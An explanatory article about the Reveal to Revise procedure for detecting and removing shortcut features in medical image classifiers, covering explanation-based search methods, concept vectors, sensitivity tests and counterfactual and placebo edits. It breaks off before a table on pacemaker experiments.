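# Reveal to Revise: auditing and correcting vision models in repeated rounds

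## What is Reveal to Revise, and what problem does it answer?

Reveal to Revise (R2R) is a procedure for finding and removing shortcuts in trained image classifiers. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid bearing on the task. In each round, explanations of the model's predictions point to suspicious features, people decide which are shortcuts, and software locates the affected images and pixels. Developers can then correct the model and audit it again. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) presented the procedure in *Reveal to Revise* at MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing, and tested it on images of skin lesions and hand X-rays.

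### The band-aid problem

Researchers train classifiers for melanoma and other conditions on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images. Some of the images show a colourful band-aid next to the lesion, and all of these belong to one class, the melanocytic nevus, an ordinary benign mole. A network that learns to associate band-aids with moles makes fewer errors in training, but it may then classify a melanoma as harmless because the patient wore a band-aid.

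Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, trained VGG-16, a standard image network, on this collection. ISIC 2019 came without a labelled test set, so they held back 10% of the training images for testing. The network reached 82.15% accuracy on these, which gave no sign of a problem with band-aids. They then took the network's internal activity pattern for "band-aid" and added it to the processing of every image. The average probability of "mole" rose from 0.51 to 0.94, and that of the correct diagnosis fell from 0.97 to 0.11. Because this was a strong intervention inside the network, it shows how far the band-aid signal can shift a prediction, but not how often real band-aids had done so.

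The effect was more modest in a test with real band-aids. Pahde and colleagues cut band-aids out of some pictures and pasted them into test images of all classes. Their VGG-16 scored 80.1% on the untouched images and 71.5% on the altered ones. Some of that drop may have occurred because the pasted band-aids covered parts of lesions, rather than because the model responded to the band-aids themselves.

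Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because the test images come from the same pool as the training images. Band-aids appear beside moles there too, so the shortcut gives the right answer whenever it applies. Anders and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They coloured a fifth of the training images of one digit and trained a number of small networks. All of the networks reached about 99% on a test set with the same colouring. When the researchers coloured every test image, some networks lost little accuracy, while others dropped to 10%, the score a network gets by answering with the same digit every time. The usual test had not revealed this difference. Anders and colleagues also expected a repaired model to score lower on the usual test, because it would no longer use an artifact that helps there.

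Researchers often call such a model a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic until a 1907 investigation found that it was reading its examiner's body language. Many papers also use the term "bias". An artifact is the concrete thing in the image that serves as a shortcut, such as the band-aid.

### What there is to see inside a classifier

An image classifier of this type passes a picture through a stack of layers. Each layer has many neurons, and each neuron outputs numbers, called activations, that depend on the output of the layer below. The last layer gives a score for every class.

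Attribution methods divide one such score among the parts of the input. R2R mostly uses Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backward through the network. Each neuron distributes what it receives among the neurons that fed it, according to how much they contributed. Every pixel $p$ ends up with a relevance $R_p$, and the total is preserved at each step, so $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. Drawing these relevances over the image gives a heatmap. Since the score passes through all the layers, LRP also yields a relevance for every neuron.

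A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output, but often not which features the network detected there. Describing those features requires concepts, which are recurring visual features that the network represents internally, such as "band-aid" or "dark border". Sometimes a single neuron represents a concept, but often one neuron responds to several unrelated things, or several neurons respond to the same thing. Researchers therefore also describe a concept as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of activations across a whole layer. A concept activation vector (CAV) is such a direction. To obtain one for "band-aid", a researcher collects images with and without the band-aid, records their activations in one layer and fits a simple linear classifier that separates the two groups. The classifier's weights are the vector. In the 2023 R2R paper, the vector points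 from artifact images to clean ones. The later extension points it toward the artifact, which is easier to work with because a high score along the vector then means that the artifact is probably present.

Fine-tuning means briefly continuing to train a finished network, usually with altered data or an altered objective. In the 2023 experiments, it changed only the last layers and lasted ten epochs (passes through the training data). An alternative is to delete the affected images and retrain from scratch. Anders and colleagues objected that this also discards any valid information in those images, which does the most harm when data are scarce, and that the original model may have been very expensive to train.

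### Where the cycle came from

The detection half of R2R goes back to a 2019 study of a horse classifier, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined a model trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The model recognised horses in the benchmark very well, but in some pictures the LRP heatmaps were brightest in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there that nobody had noticed. Removing the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

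Someone had to look at individual heatmaps to find this, which does not scale to large datasets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also points out that a handful of clean heatmaps does not show that a model consistently avoids such behaviour. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes heatmaps for all images of a class and clusters them, so that each cluster corresponds to one way of reaching the prediction. For horses, it produced four clusters: one centred on horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding scenery, and two on the source tag, in upright and in wide pictures. SpRAy also exposed a neural network that recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they earlier went through heatmaps for all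 20 classes by hand.

SpRAy finds shortcuts but doesn't correct the model. Correction through explanations began with explanatory interactive learning, which Teso and Kersting described in the 2018 preprint *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, a year before the conference version. Their algorithm picks an example, predicts its label and shows a user which parts of the input drove the prediction. If the label is right but the reasons are wrong, the user marks the parts that should not matter. The algorithm then makes copies of the example with random or substitute values in place of those parts, keeps the label, and retrains the model with the copies included. This method already repeats explanation and correction, but Pahde and colleagues consider it a drawback that a person has to study predictions one at a time.

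Anders and colleagues combined the two lines of work. They scaled SpRAy up to ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes and more than a million pictures, and used the suspicious clusters as example sets for fitting CAVs. They then used the CAV to reduce the artifact's influence, either by training the network further or by inserting a filter into it. They named the framework Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) and published the journal version in 2022.

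R2R kept most of these methods and added three things. The first was inspecting single concepts with Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), alongside SpRAy. CRP shows what one neuron or channel contributed to a prediction and where in the image. In the hand X-rays, CRP showed that a model was using the "L" markers that radiologists place beside the hand, while SpRAy had produced no cluster for them.

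R2R also automatically derives artifact masks from the CAV. These masks mark the pixels an artifact occupies, and several correction methods need them. Previously, people drew them by hand or wrote special rules for each artifact.

The third addition made evaluation part of the cycle. Earlier work mostly measured corrected models on the original test set or a clean one. With masks, one can also cut the artifact out and paste it into other test images (a poisoned test set) to see how far performance drops, or measure what percentage of an image's relevance still falls inside the mask (the artifact relevance). But because correction and evaluation use the same masks, a faulty mask affects both. If an automatic mask misses half of a band-aid, the correction is weaker than it should be, and the evaluation doesn't count the relevance on the missing half.

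Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, both of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, co-authored the SpRAy, ClArC and R2R papers. These papers belong to one group's research programme, so the later ones do not independently confirm the earlier ones.

### The algorithm as a loop

The published algorithm takes a biased model and its labelled training data and returns a corrected model. It first searches the model for weaknesses. If it finds any, it runs the remaining steps in the order below and then searches the revised model again.

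| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Identify weaknesses with SpRAy or CRP | current model, training images | suspicious clusters or concepts |
| Label artifact images | current model, training images, the weakness found | the set of images that contain the artifact |
| Fit a CAV | current model, artifact images, training images | a direction for the artifact in one layer |
| Locate the artifact | current model, CAV, artifact images | artifact masks |
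| Correct the model | current model, training images, and either the CAV or the masks | a revised model |
| Re-evaluate | revised model, images with labels, masks | performance and remaining sensitivity to the artifact |

The correction step needs either the CAV or the masks, depending on the method. ClArC works on the CAV, the direction inside the network. RRR and CDEP, the two alternatives in the 2023 paper, penalise the model for using the masked pixels. In the band-aid case, CAV-based and mask-based correction both reduced the damage without removing it.

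The loop ends when, in the paper's words, "no more model weaknesses can be detected". That depends on the search as well as the model, so the loop can also end while the model still relies on a shortcut that neither SpRAy nor CRP has revealed. This can happen with the worst shortcuts, because both techniques largely look for unusual behaviour, and a shortcut that dominates a class is not unusual within that class.

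In the pseudocode, whether the loop continues depends only on the new search, not on the re-evaluation scores. A failed correction therefore gets a second attempt only if the search flags the same artifact again, or if a person reads the scores and steps in. The pseudocode also has no separate line for human judgement, which is part of the first step. There, someone with expertise has to decide whether an unusual cluster counts as a weakness at all, because it may reflect a rare but medically sound way of recognising a disease.

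### The 2025 extension

Labelling still took a lot of work in the original procedure. SpRAy or CRP finds some of the images with the artifact but rarely all of them, and a CAV fitted to a small or mislabelled set may point in a poor direction. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, added a second, smaller loop to address this. It fits a first CAV using the few artifact images already found, then ranks all images still labelled clean by how strongly they activate the CAV. A person reviews the highest-scoring images, rather than the whole dataset, and corrects their labels. The algorithm refits the CAV with the corrected labels and repeats the process until the labels stop changing, then computes the masks.

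The 2023 experiments covered two image datasets and three convolutional networks. The 2025 extension by Pahde and colleagues covered skin lesions, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms, and included a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. Some of their artifacts, such as a general change in brightness, have no location that a mask could capture, so they corrected these with methods that use only the CAV. Their outer loop runs until the model has "converged", but the algorithm gives no numerical test for this, so in practice deciding when to stop is a matter of judgement.

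The papers call the method Reveal to Revise, R2R or Reveal2Revise. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2025) describes an unrelated method with nearly the same name, a "Reveal-to-Revise" loop for training generative models. That loop adjusts the generator during training whenever the generator's internal signals correlate with bias indicators that the developers specified beforehand. R2R instead starts from a trained classifier and is meant for shortcuts that nobody anticipated.

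## How are suspicious concepts found?

Developers who use R2R start without a list of suspected artifacts, so they need a way to find ones they haven't thought of. They can search the images for groups that the model classifies in an unusual way, or search the network's neurons for concepts unrelated to the task.

Most of these methods start from the same table. LRP gives every neuron in a layer a relevance for every image, so $n$ images and $m$ neurons yield a table with $n$ rows and $m$ columns. Comparing rows shows which images the model classifies for similar reasons, and comparing columns shows which neurons contribute to the same predictions. In a convolutional network, each column stands for a channel, which applies one filter across the image. Researchers usually keep only the channel's highest relevance in each image (max-pooling), which discards where in the image it occurred.

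### Clustering images by their explanations

SpRAy compares images. In the original version, Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the input heatmaps of each class by spectral clustering, which links each item to its nearest neighbours and looks for groups with few links between them. The eigenvalues of a matrix built from these links suggest how many groups there are. If a few eigenvalues lie near zero and a clear gap follows, there is roughly one group for each of them. Large gaps for the aeroplane class suggested that the network had several very distinct strategies, one of which was the padding shortcut.

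The researchers then plotted the heatmaps with t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close, and looked at the images in each cluster. Two horse photographs with the same predicted label can end up in different clusters because one heatmap is brightest on the rider and the other on the source tag.

In the 2025 extension, Pahde and colleagues measured the difference between two images with the cosine distance. If $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the lists of relevances for images $i$ and $j$, then

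$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{r_i \cdot r_j}{\|r_i\|\,\|r_j\|}.$$

The distance is zero when both lists have the same proportions, whatever their overall size. Calculating it for every pair gives an $n \times n$ matrix, which software reduces to two dimensions for plotting. A person then inspects the clusters that lie apart from the rest. The analysis has to cover one class at a time, because otherwise the clusters may match the classes.

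Input heatmaps are similar only if they are bright in the same places. Clustering them therefore works for a source tag that is always in the lower left corner, but it may miss a ruler, which can lie anywhere beside a lesion and at any angle. SpRAy can avoid this problem by clustering latent relevances, which are the relevances of neurons in an intermediate layer. After max-pooling, two images with rulers in different places can have nearly the same latent relevances if the same neurons responded to both rulers.

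Pahde and colleagues compared the two versions on melanoma images from ISIC 2019, using ResNet50, a convolutional network with four main blocks. Clustering the input heatmaps produced a group of images with the black circle that a microscope leaves around the lesion. Clustering the latent relevances from the third block produced a more varied group of images with the circle, and another group with rulers. The ruler images were scattered across the plot of input heatmaps, so clustering those heatmaps alone would have given no reason to suspect rulers.

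Inspecting every cluster of every class takes a long time on a large dataset, so Anders and colleagues ranked the classes by how cleanly a linear boundary could separate their clusters (Fisher discriminant analysis). Reviewers could then start with the classes whose clusters were most clearly separated.

### Listing a model's strategies with PCX

Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), a 2024 method from the same research group, also uses max-pooled latent relevances but doesn't depend on outliers. It fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the images of a class as a blend of $K$ bell-shaped clouds:

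$$p(r) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(r;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

The centre $\mu_k$ of each cloud is a prototype that gives the typical relevance of every neuron for one strategy for reaching the prediction, and $\pi_k$ gives the approximate share of images that follow that strategy. Pahde and colleagues displayed the results in a grid with a column for each prototype and a row for each concept. Each column includes a few representative images, and each cell contains the concept's average relevance for that prototype. A reviewer can see which neurons matter for a strategy and what its images have in common, even if the strategy is very frequent.

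### Inspecting and clustering neurons

CRP starts like ordinary LRP, passing the class score backward through the network to a chosen layer. There it keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the relevance of the others to zero, and continues back to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows only the parts of the image that affected the prediction through that channel.

A single heatmap rarely shows clearly what a channel represents, so R2R combines CRP with Relevance Maximization, which ranks the training images by how much the channel contributed to the prediction and shows the top ones. Pahde and colleagues darkened the irrelevant background in these images, leaving, for example, only the band-aid visible. The older Activation Maximization ranks images by how strongly the channel responds, even if that response doesn't affect the prediction. A channel might respond to every hair in a skin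 image and still contribute nothing to the melanoma score.

The top-ranked images can also serve as the first examples for labelling an artifact. Pahde and colleagues considered CRP ideal for large datasets because the number of channels does not grow with the number of images. CRP also found the "L" markers in hand X-rays, which SpRAy had missed. However, a single layer of ResNet50 can have over a thousand channels, so a reviewer needs a way to decide which to look at first.

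Suspicious concepts can be found by clustering the neurons. The procedure takes the table of max-pooled relevances and calculates the cosine distance between its columns, one for each neuron. Two neurons are close if their relevance rises and falls across the same images. t-SNE or UMAP, a similar technique, then turns the resulting $m \times m$ matrix into a map with one point per neuron. A reviewer can pick out outliers by eye or with the Local Outlier Factor, an algorithm that flags points in sparser surroundings than their neighbours, and then looks at the top-ranked images for those neurons. The method assumes that the network has several neurons for the same concept. Otherwise there would be no dense groups of similar neurons for an outlier to stand apart from.

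In the ResNet50 trained on ISIC 2019, Pahde and colleagues found two outlying groups for melanoma, one related to rulers and the other to a bluish tint. They also found rulers for benign keratosis, a harmless skin growth, and the same neurons were responsible in both classes.

Data-agnostic Representation Analysis (DORA) compares neurons by their activations instead. For each neuron, it generates images that activate the neuron strongly, or chooses them from a dataset, and records how strongly the other neurons in the layer respond. These responses form a vector for each neuron, and DORA compares the vectors using its own distance function. Neurons that react to similar things are close together on the map. In the same network, DORA's outliers included neurons for rulers and for white hair.

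DORA does not use relevances, so it shows what the network can detect but not whether this affects a particular diagnosis. For example, it may find a neuron that detects rulers but has no influence on the melanoma score. Clustering by relevance is more specific because the relevances come from the predictions for one class.

### The 2025 comparison

Pahde and colleagues tried several of these methods on four medical datasets: ISIC 2019, HyperKvasir (endoscopy images), CheXpert (chest X-rays) and PTB-XL (electrocardiograms, or ECGs). Some artifacts were already in the data. The researchers inserted others into a fixed share of one class to know exactly which examples contained them. The table gives their results for six artifacts. The SpRAy column shows results for latent relevances.

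| Artifact | Network | SpRAy | Clustering neurons by relevance | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope circle, inserted into 20% of melanoma images | ResNet50 | outlying cluster | large outlying group | separate prototype |
| Timestamp, inserted into 10% of images with disease | ResNet50 | outlying cluster | coherent group, not a clear outlier | separate prototype |
| Extra brightness, inserted into 10% of X-rays with an enlarged heart | VGG-16 | outlying cluster | not found | separate prototype |
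| Static noise, inserted into 50% of ECGs with a thickened left ventricle | XResNet50 | coherent cluster, not an outlier | outlying group | separate prototype |
| Pacemaker, already in the X-rays | VGG-16 | outlying cluster | outlying group | no clear prototype |
| Insertion tube, already in the endoscopy images | VGG-16 | coherent cluster, not an outlier | coherent group | separate prototype |

Each of these artifacts was found by at least one method, but no method made all six stand out. Brightness was hard to find among the neurons because it isn't obvious from a neuron's representative images that they share it. PCX identified two neurons that were highly relevant for the brightened X-rays, but their top-ranked images were difficult to interpret. PCX gave no separate prototype for pacemakers because the artifact appeared across several prototypes. One neuron that seemed to respond to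 pacemakers and similar objects was highly relevant in all of those prototypes.

Some of the finds were unplanned. While looking for the inserted microscope circle, Pahde and colleagues also found a cluster with a different type of black circle. On the unaltered skin images, PCX revealed that the model had a strategy of recognising moles by reddish skin.

The comparison includes no detection rates. The researchers judged from plots whether a cluster stood out, and for the inserted artifacts they knew what to look for. A reviewer without that knowledge might have missed a coherent cluster in the middle of the plot, such as the one for insertion tubes. The results therefore show that the explanations contained traces of the artifacts, but not how often an unprepared reviewer would notice them.

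### When the shortcut is the model's main strategy

An outlier search relies on most images or neurons being normal. If a shortcut drives the predictions for half of a class, the affected images form one of the largest clusters on the map. Each lies close to many similar images, so neither a person looking for isolated points nor the Local Outlier Factor is likely to flag them. If every image of the class contains the artifact, there may be no separate cluster, because there are no clean images to contrast with.

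In the ECG experiment, Pahde and colleagues replaced the first second of one lead with a constant high value in half of the recordings of one class. SpRAy grouped these recordings together, but they looked like normal behaviour for the class. The timestamp, which was in only 10% of the images in its class, did form an outlying cluster.

An artifact that is rare among images, however, is not necessarily rare among neurons, and vice versa. The ECG noise was common among the recordings, but the neurons that responded to it still stood apart from the others. The paper's main text counts this noise among the artifacts that may not appear as outlying concepts, although the appendix reports an outlying group of neurons for it. For the timestamp, the images were outliers, but the neurons were not clearly so. It therefore makes sense to search both the images and the neurons, since a shortcut too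 common to stand out in one may still stand out in the other.

Pahde and colleagues recommend PCX for dominant shortcuts, since it describes common strategies as well as rare ones. In the ECG data, one prototype clearly relied on the noise and covered 50% of the test recordings in the class, exactly the share the researchers had altered. But PCX requires someone to examine every prototype, including those that look ordinary.

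PCX can still fail, as it did with a vision transformer trained on the timestamped endoscopy images. The prototypes PCX found differed in clinically valid features, and none focused mainly on the timestamp. Yet inserting the timestamp into every test image reduced the model's accuracy from 93% to 42%. The rate at which it wrongly reported disease rose from 1% to 70%. The model clearly depended on the timestamp, but a developer looking only at the prototypes would probably have missed this.

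Vision transformers themselves may cause part of the difficulty. Pahde and colleagues note that neurons in the last layer can have positive or negative activations, so the size of an activation doesn't indicate how strongly a concept is present. However, both SpRAy and PCX detected the added brightness in a transformer trained on chest X-rays.

### The objection that explanations miss unsuspected shortcuts

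Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues had questioned this whole approach in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained models that demonstrably relied on planted artifacts, then tested whether explanations would reveal this to a user who didn't know what the artifact was. They examined three types: attributions such as heatmaps, tests of a model's sensitivity to a given concept, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. All three were ineffective for such a user, especially if the artifact was hard to see, like a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes indicated that a model depended on an artifact when it didn't.

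The main difficulty is recognising a shortcut in an explanation without already suspecting it. A user can't identify blur as the problem from a heatmap that is bright all over, and a concept test requires the user to name the concept first.

SpRAy and PCX partly answer this objection because they compare the explanations of many images. A reviewer can look for what the images in a cluster have in common instead of guessing the artifact from one heatmap. Both methods exposed the added brightness in the 2025 experiments, which is fairly similar to blur because it has no particular location. SpRAy also led to the discovery of the padding shortcut for aeroplanes, which the researchers had overlooked when they inspected heatmaps by hand.

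These successes don't show how many shortcuts the methods miss. Measuring that would require one team to plant artifacts and another to search for them without knowing what they were or whether there were any. Neither R2R paper reports such a test, so the objection is still a reason to doubt that a model has no shortcuts when a search finds none.

### Discovering several shortcut groups at once

In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) at King's College London take a different approach, starting from an attribute that might be a shortcut, such as a patient's sex or the hospital where an image was made. Their method looks for the various places in the images where the model may be picking up that attribute. An earlier version averaged over the whole dataset, which could hide a pattern that occurs only in some images.

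The method compares the audited model with two additional ones. A reference model learns the same task from training data in which the attribute is roughly balanced across the labels, and an attribute model learns to predict the attribute itself. The software divides each image into a grid and ranks the cells by their attribution in each model. This gives three lists of ranks per image: $u$ for the audited model, $v$ for the attribute model and $w$ for the reference model. Two partial correlations then measure how closely the audited model's focus matches that of each additional model:

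$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}} = \operatorname{corr}(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w}), \qquad \rho_{\text{task}} = \operatorname{corr}(r_{u|v},\, r_{w|v}).$$

Here $r_{u|w}$ is the part of $u$ left after a linear regression on $w$, and the other terms are defined the same way. A high $\rho_{\text{shortcut}}$ means that the audited model and the attribute model emphasise similar regions beyond what the reference model explains. Each correlation is a sum of contributions from single grid cells, so it can be drawn as a map. The researchers kept the positive contributions, joined each image's shortcut and task maps, and sorted the results into eight groups. They mainly used non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows an image to belong partly to several groups, because in most cases it helped them find more of the model's errors than K-means, which puts each image in exactly one group.

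Achara and colleagues tested whether the groups could help auditors find misclassified images. They deliberately trained the audited models on skewed data, then split a balanced test set in half. They estimated the error rate of each group on one half and used it to rank the images in the other by risk. If the ranking were useless, the top 20% of images would contain about 20% of the errors. The actual percentages were higher:

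| Dataset and task | Attribute | Errors in top 20%, ResNet50 | Errors in top 20%, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: blond hair | gender | 59.3% | 63.5% |
| CheXpert: fluid around the lungs | recorded sex | 40.2% | 57.1% |
| Waterbirds: land bird or water bird | background | 73.8% | 48.1% |
| Camelyon17: tumour in lymph-node tissue | medical centre | 46.2% | 43.4% |
| ISIC 2019: melanoma or mole | source collection | 31.5% | 40.2% |

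The gain was smallest for ResNet50 on skin lesions. Achara and colleagues point out that a fixed grid suits datasets whose images line up, such as faces and chest X-rays, better than those where the subject can be anywhere. The chest X-ray maps were also easy to interpret. Shortcut contributions were concentrated around the breast shadow and other areas outside the lungs, and task contributions in the lungs.

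Ranking images from lowest to highest $\rho_{\text{task}}$, however, caught more errors than the groups did in nine of the ten cases. Ranking them by $\rho_{\text{shortcut}}$ alone did much worse, and was about as good as chance on Camelyon17 and ISIC 2019. Errors were thus easier to predict from a lack of agreement with the reference model than from agreement with the attribute model. The groups are mainly useful for showing an auditor where in the images to look.

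The selection also depends on the training run. When the researchers retrained the models, only about 26% to 53% of the selected images were the same, compared with the 20% expected by chance. An auditor could therefore use the list to decide what to inspect first, but shouldn't treat it as a fixed record of affected images.

Unlike SpRAy or CRP, this method can't find a shortcut that nobody has thought of, because someone has to choose the attribute and label images for it before the search begins. Achara and colleagues suggest first running a slice-discovery method, which looks for subsets of images on which the model makes unusually many errors, and then testing the attributes it points to one at a time.

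## How is a suspicious concept confirmed as an artifact?

When a search turns up a suspicious cluster of images or group of neurons, developers need to know whether the model's predictions depend on the concept it represents and whether that dependence is invalid for the task. Experiments on the model can measure dependence, but judging validity requires knowledge of the subject, such as medicine. If the predictions don't depend on the concept, there is little to correct. If the concept is a rare but valid sign of disease, removing it would make the classifier worse.

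### Why a heatmap is not enough

A heatmap doesn't show whether a concept is medically valid, and it is only weak evidence that the model relies on that concept. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. The captions matched the pictures more reliably in some training sets than in others. The researchers tested each network on pictures without captions to find out what it relied on. They then showed heatmaps to 50 people and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

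The participants identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The heatmaps came from two gradient-based methods, so the 52% figure may not apply to LRP. But the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found are another reason for caution.

### Inserting or removing the concept

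The most direct test is to insert the concept into images or remove it from them, leave everything else unchanged, and measure how the output changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues did both with the source tag in the horse photographs. Insertion shows whether the concept can change a prediction, while removal shows whether it did so in images that already contained it. Removal is harder because something plausible has to fill the gap.

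The result can depend on which output one measures. Pahde and colleagues inserted their artificial noise into every test recording of the ECG model, and its accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%. But the rate at which it wrongly reported a thickened left ventricle rose from 0% to 43%. Overall accuracy probably changed little because the model predicts 23 heart conditions and the artifact was linked to only one of them.

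Comparing existing images with and without the concept is easier but less conclusive. Patients with pacemakers may differ from other patients in many ways, any of which could explain a difference in the model's performance. If X-rays with pacemakers also tend to contain certain text markers, the comparison can't show which of the two the model uses.

### Sensitivity along a CAV

Developers can also test dependence inside the network, without editing any images. Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs for this purpose, in a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Let $a(x)$ be the activations for image $x$ in one layer, $f_k$ the part of the network that turns these activations into a score for class $k$, and $h$ the CAV. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept is

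$$S_k(x) = \nabla_a f_k(a(x)) \cdot h.$$

This is positive if a small step toward the artifact would raise the score. The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which this is true:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}.$$

Kim and colleagues used all images of class $k$ as the set $X$, whereas R2R uses the images that contain the artifact. A TCAV score near 1 means a step toward the artifact would raise the class score for almost every image in $X$, and a TCAV score near 0 means the step would lower the class score for almost every image. Pahde and colleagues interpret 0.5 as no dependence and report the distance from 0.5, $|\mathrm{TCAV} - 0.5|$.

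The score can mislead because it counts only signs. A concept with a tiny but consistent effect scores 1, while a concept that strongly raises the output for half of the images and strongly lowers it for the rest scores 0.5. For more detail, Pahde and colleagues reported the sensitivities themselves for their vision transformers. The derivative also describes only the effect of a small change, which may not predict the effect of removing the whole artifact.

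Any set of images yields a CAV, even a random one, so Kim and colleagues refitted each CAV many times, typically 500, using different random images as the counterexamples. They accepted a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5 across these runs. This check eliminated a misleading result that "dotted" was important for recognising zebras. In the caption experiment, the TCAV scores closely matched what the networks relied on, as measured by the test without captions.

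### Counterfactual images

Some objects are too difficult to cut out or paste in by hand. A pacemaker in a chest X-ray, for example, overlaps the anatomy and has wires leading to the heart. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) used an image generator to create counterfactuals, which show what the same X-ray might have looked like with or without a pacemaker.

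The FastDiME method partly covers the X-ray with noise, then removes it in small steps. At each step, a separate pacemaker classifier steers the image toward the desired version, while a penalty keeps it close to the original. In the second half of the process, FastDiME also confines the changes to the regions that differ most from the original. The audited model then classifies the original and the edited image. For 1,000 face photographs, FastDiME took about 46 minutes, compared with more than 12 hours for the method it is based on.

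The main risk is that the generator changes more of the image than the pacemaker. It may have learned from its training data that pacemakers and enlarged hearts go together, and so alter the heart when it removes the device. Weng and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the pacemaker classifier only on images of diseased patients and by restricting the area of change, but they still found that some counterfactuals changed more than intended. The method also requires images labeled for the suspected concept, so it can only test concepts that are already under suspicion.

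### Why the test needs a control edit

A model's output may change because of the edit itself, regardless of which concept the edit was meant to add or remove. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports this problem with PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), a loop that proposes image edits, tests how strongly each one affects the model, and retrains the model on edited images. One version of PEEL proposes edits by comparing images that are difficult for the model with images it classifies correctly and confidently.

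To test a concept, this version removes it from the most confidently classified images or adds it to the most difficult ones. The edit passes if it shifts the model's score significantly more than slight blurring or a slight change in brightness does. But because the selected images have extremely high or low scores, almost any large edit tends to move their scores toward the middle. The blurring and brightness changes are too small to reveal this effect.

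Alavi therefore tried placebo edits, which are as large as the real ones but leave the suspected concept in place. These edits replaced one water background with another, moved a watermark, or swapped an object for another of the same type. When edits only had to outperform simple pixel changes, 10 of 30 placebos passed as real shortcuts. When edits also had to outperform a placebo of the same kind, none of the placebos passed, while all 34 real edits from the first round still did.

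After retraining, 9 of 28 repeat tests with the simple controls suggested that a model still relied on a shortcut it had been trained to ignore, but none did with the stricter placebo control. However, Alavi added the placebo control after seeing the initial results, and the images were composites in which software could swap the background exactly, which is rarely possible with medical images.

A generative editor can shift the score by redrawing part of an image, even if the content stays the same. To control for this, Alavi had the editor redraw the same region with its existing content, but this changed the detected background in up to 23% of cases. The edits themselves were also unreliable. Only 14% to 43% of those that passed an automatic check changed the background, although some were not meant to. If an edit does not affect the output, developers should first check that it removed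 or added the concept.

Counting only changed labels can also miss a model's dependence on a shortcut. When Alavi planted eight shortcuts in the same images, altering one rarely changed the predicted class because the others still supported it. A test based on changed labels found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while measuring changes in the score revealed all eight.

The published R2R algorithms do not specify a placebo control. For band-aids, a suitable control would be a patch of plain skin of the same size, pasted in the same place. Any additional drop in accuracy with the band-aid would be due to its appearance rather than to the part of the lesion it covers.

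### Kinds of artifact

Once dependence is established, reviewers have to decide whether it is invalid. The 2025 paper by Pahde and colleagues distinguishes several kinds of artifact:

| Kind | Example | Consequence for the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant object | watermark from a medical device | any dependence is invalid |
| Object with medical meaning but no causal role | skin marker used by a dermatologist | reviewers need to know why the object is there |
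| Artifact without a location | change in colour or brightness between scanners | developers can alter the whole image or use a CAV, but can't cut the artifact out |
| Artifact entangled with a valid feature | skin tone mixed with colour patterns that indicate a lesion | a test may measure both at once |

These categories overlap, since a change in brightness is irrelevant to the diagnosis and also has no location. Skin markers are harder to judge than watermarks because they can carry real information. In ISIC 2019 they tend to appear beside malignant lesions, perhaps because dermatologists mark the lesions that worry them. If so, a model that uses markers would be relying on a doctor's suspicion, which isn't available for a patient no doctor has examined.

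Entangled features are hard to confirm as artifacts because showing that the model depends on the mixture doesn't reveal which part is responsible. The bluish tint that Pahde and colleagues found among the melanoma neurons could in principle come from the camera or the lesion. Adding a blue tint to the whole image might change the prediction in either case.

A concept can also be valid for one class and invalid for another. Kim and colleagues used TCAV to examine a model that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. The model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and its predictions of grade 1 were sensitive to aneurysms that indicate a higher grade. The doctor they consulted wanted the model to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1. Deleting the concept from the whole network would have been the wrong correction, because the aneurysms were a sign of the disease.

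### The pacemaker as a hard case

In CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, pacemakers are more common among patients with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) than among healthy patients. To test whether a classifier would use them as a shortcut, Weng and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks on data with different proportions of pacemakers. They then used FastDiME to remove or add pacemakers in a balanced test set.

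The table shows how the models' confidence in cardiomegaly changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

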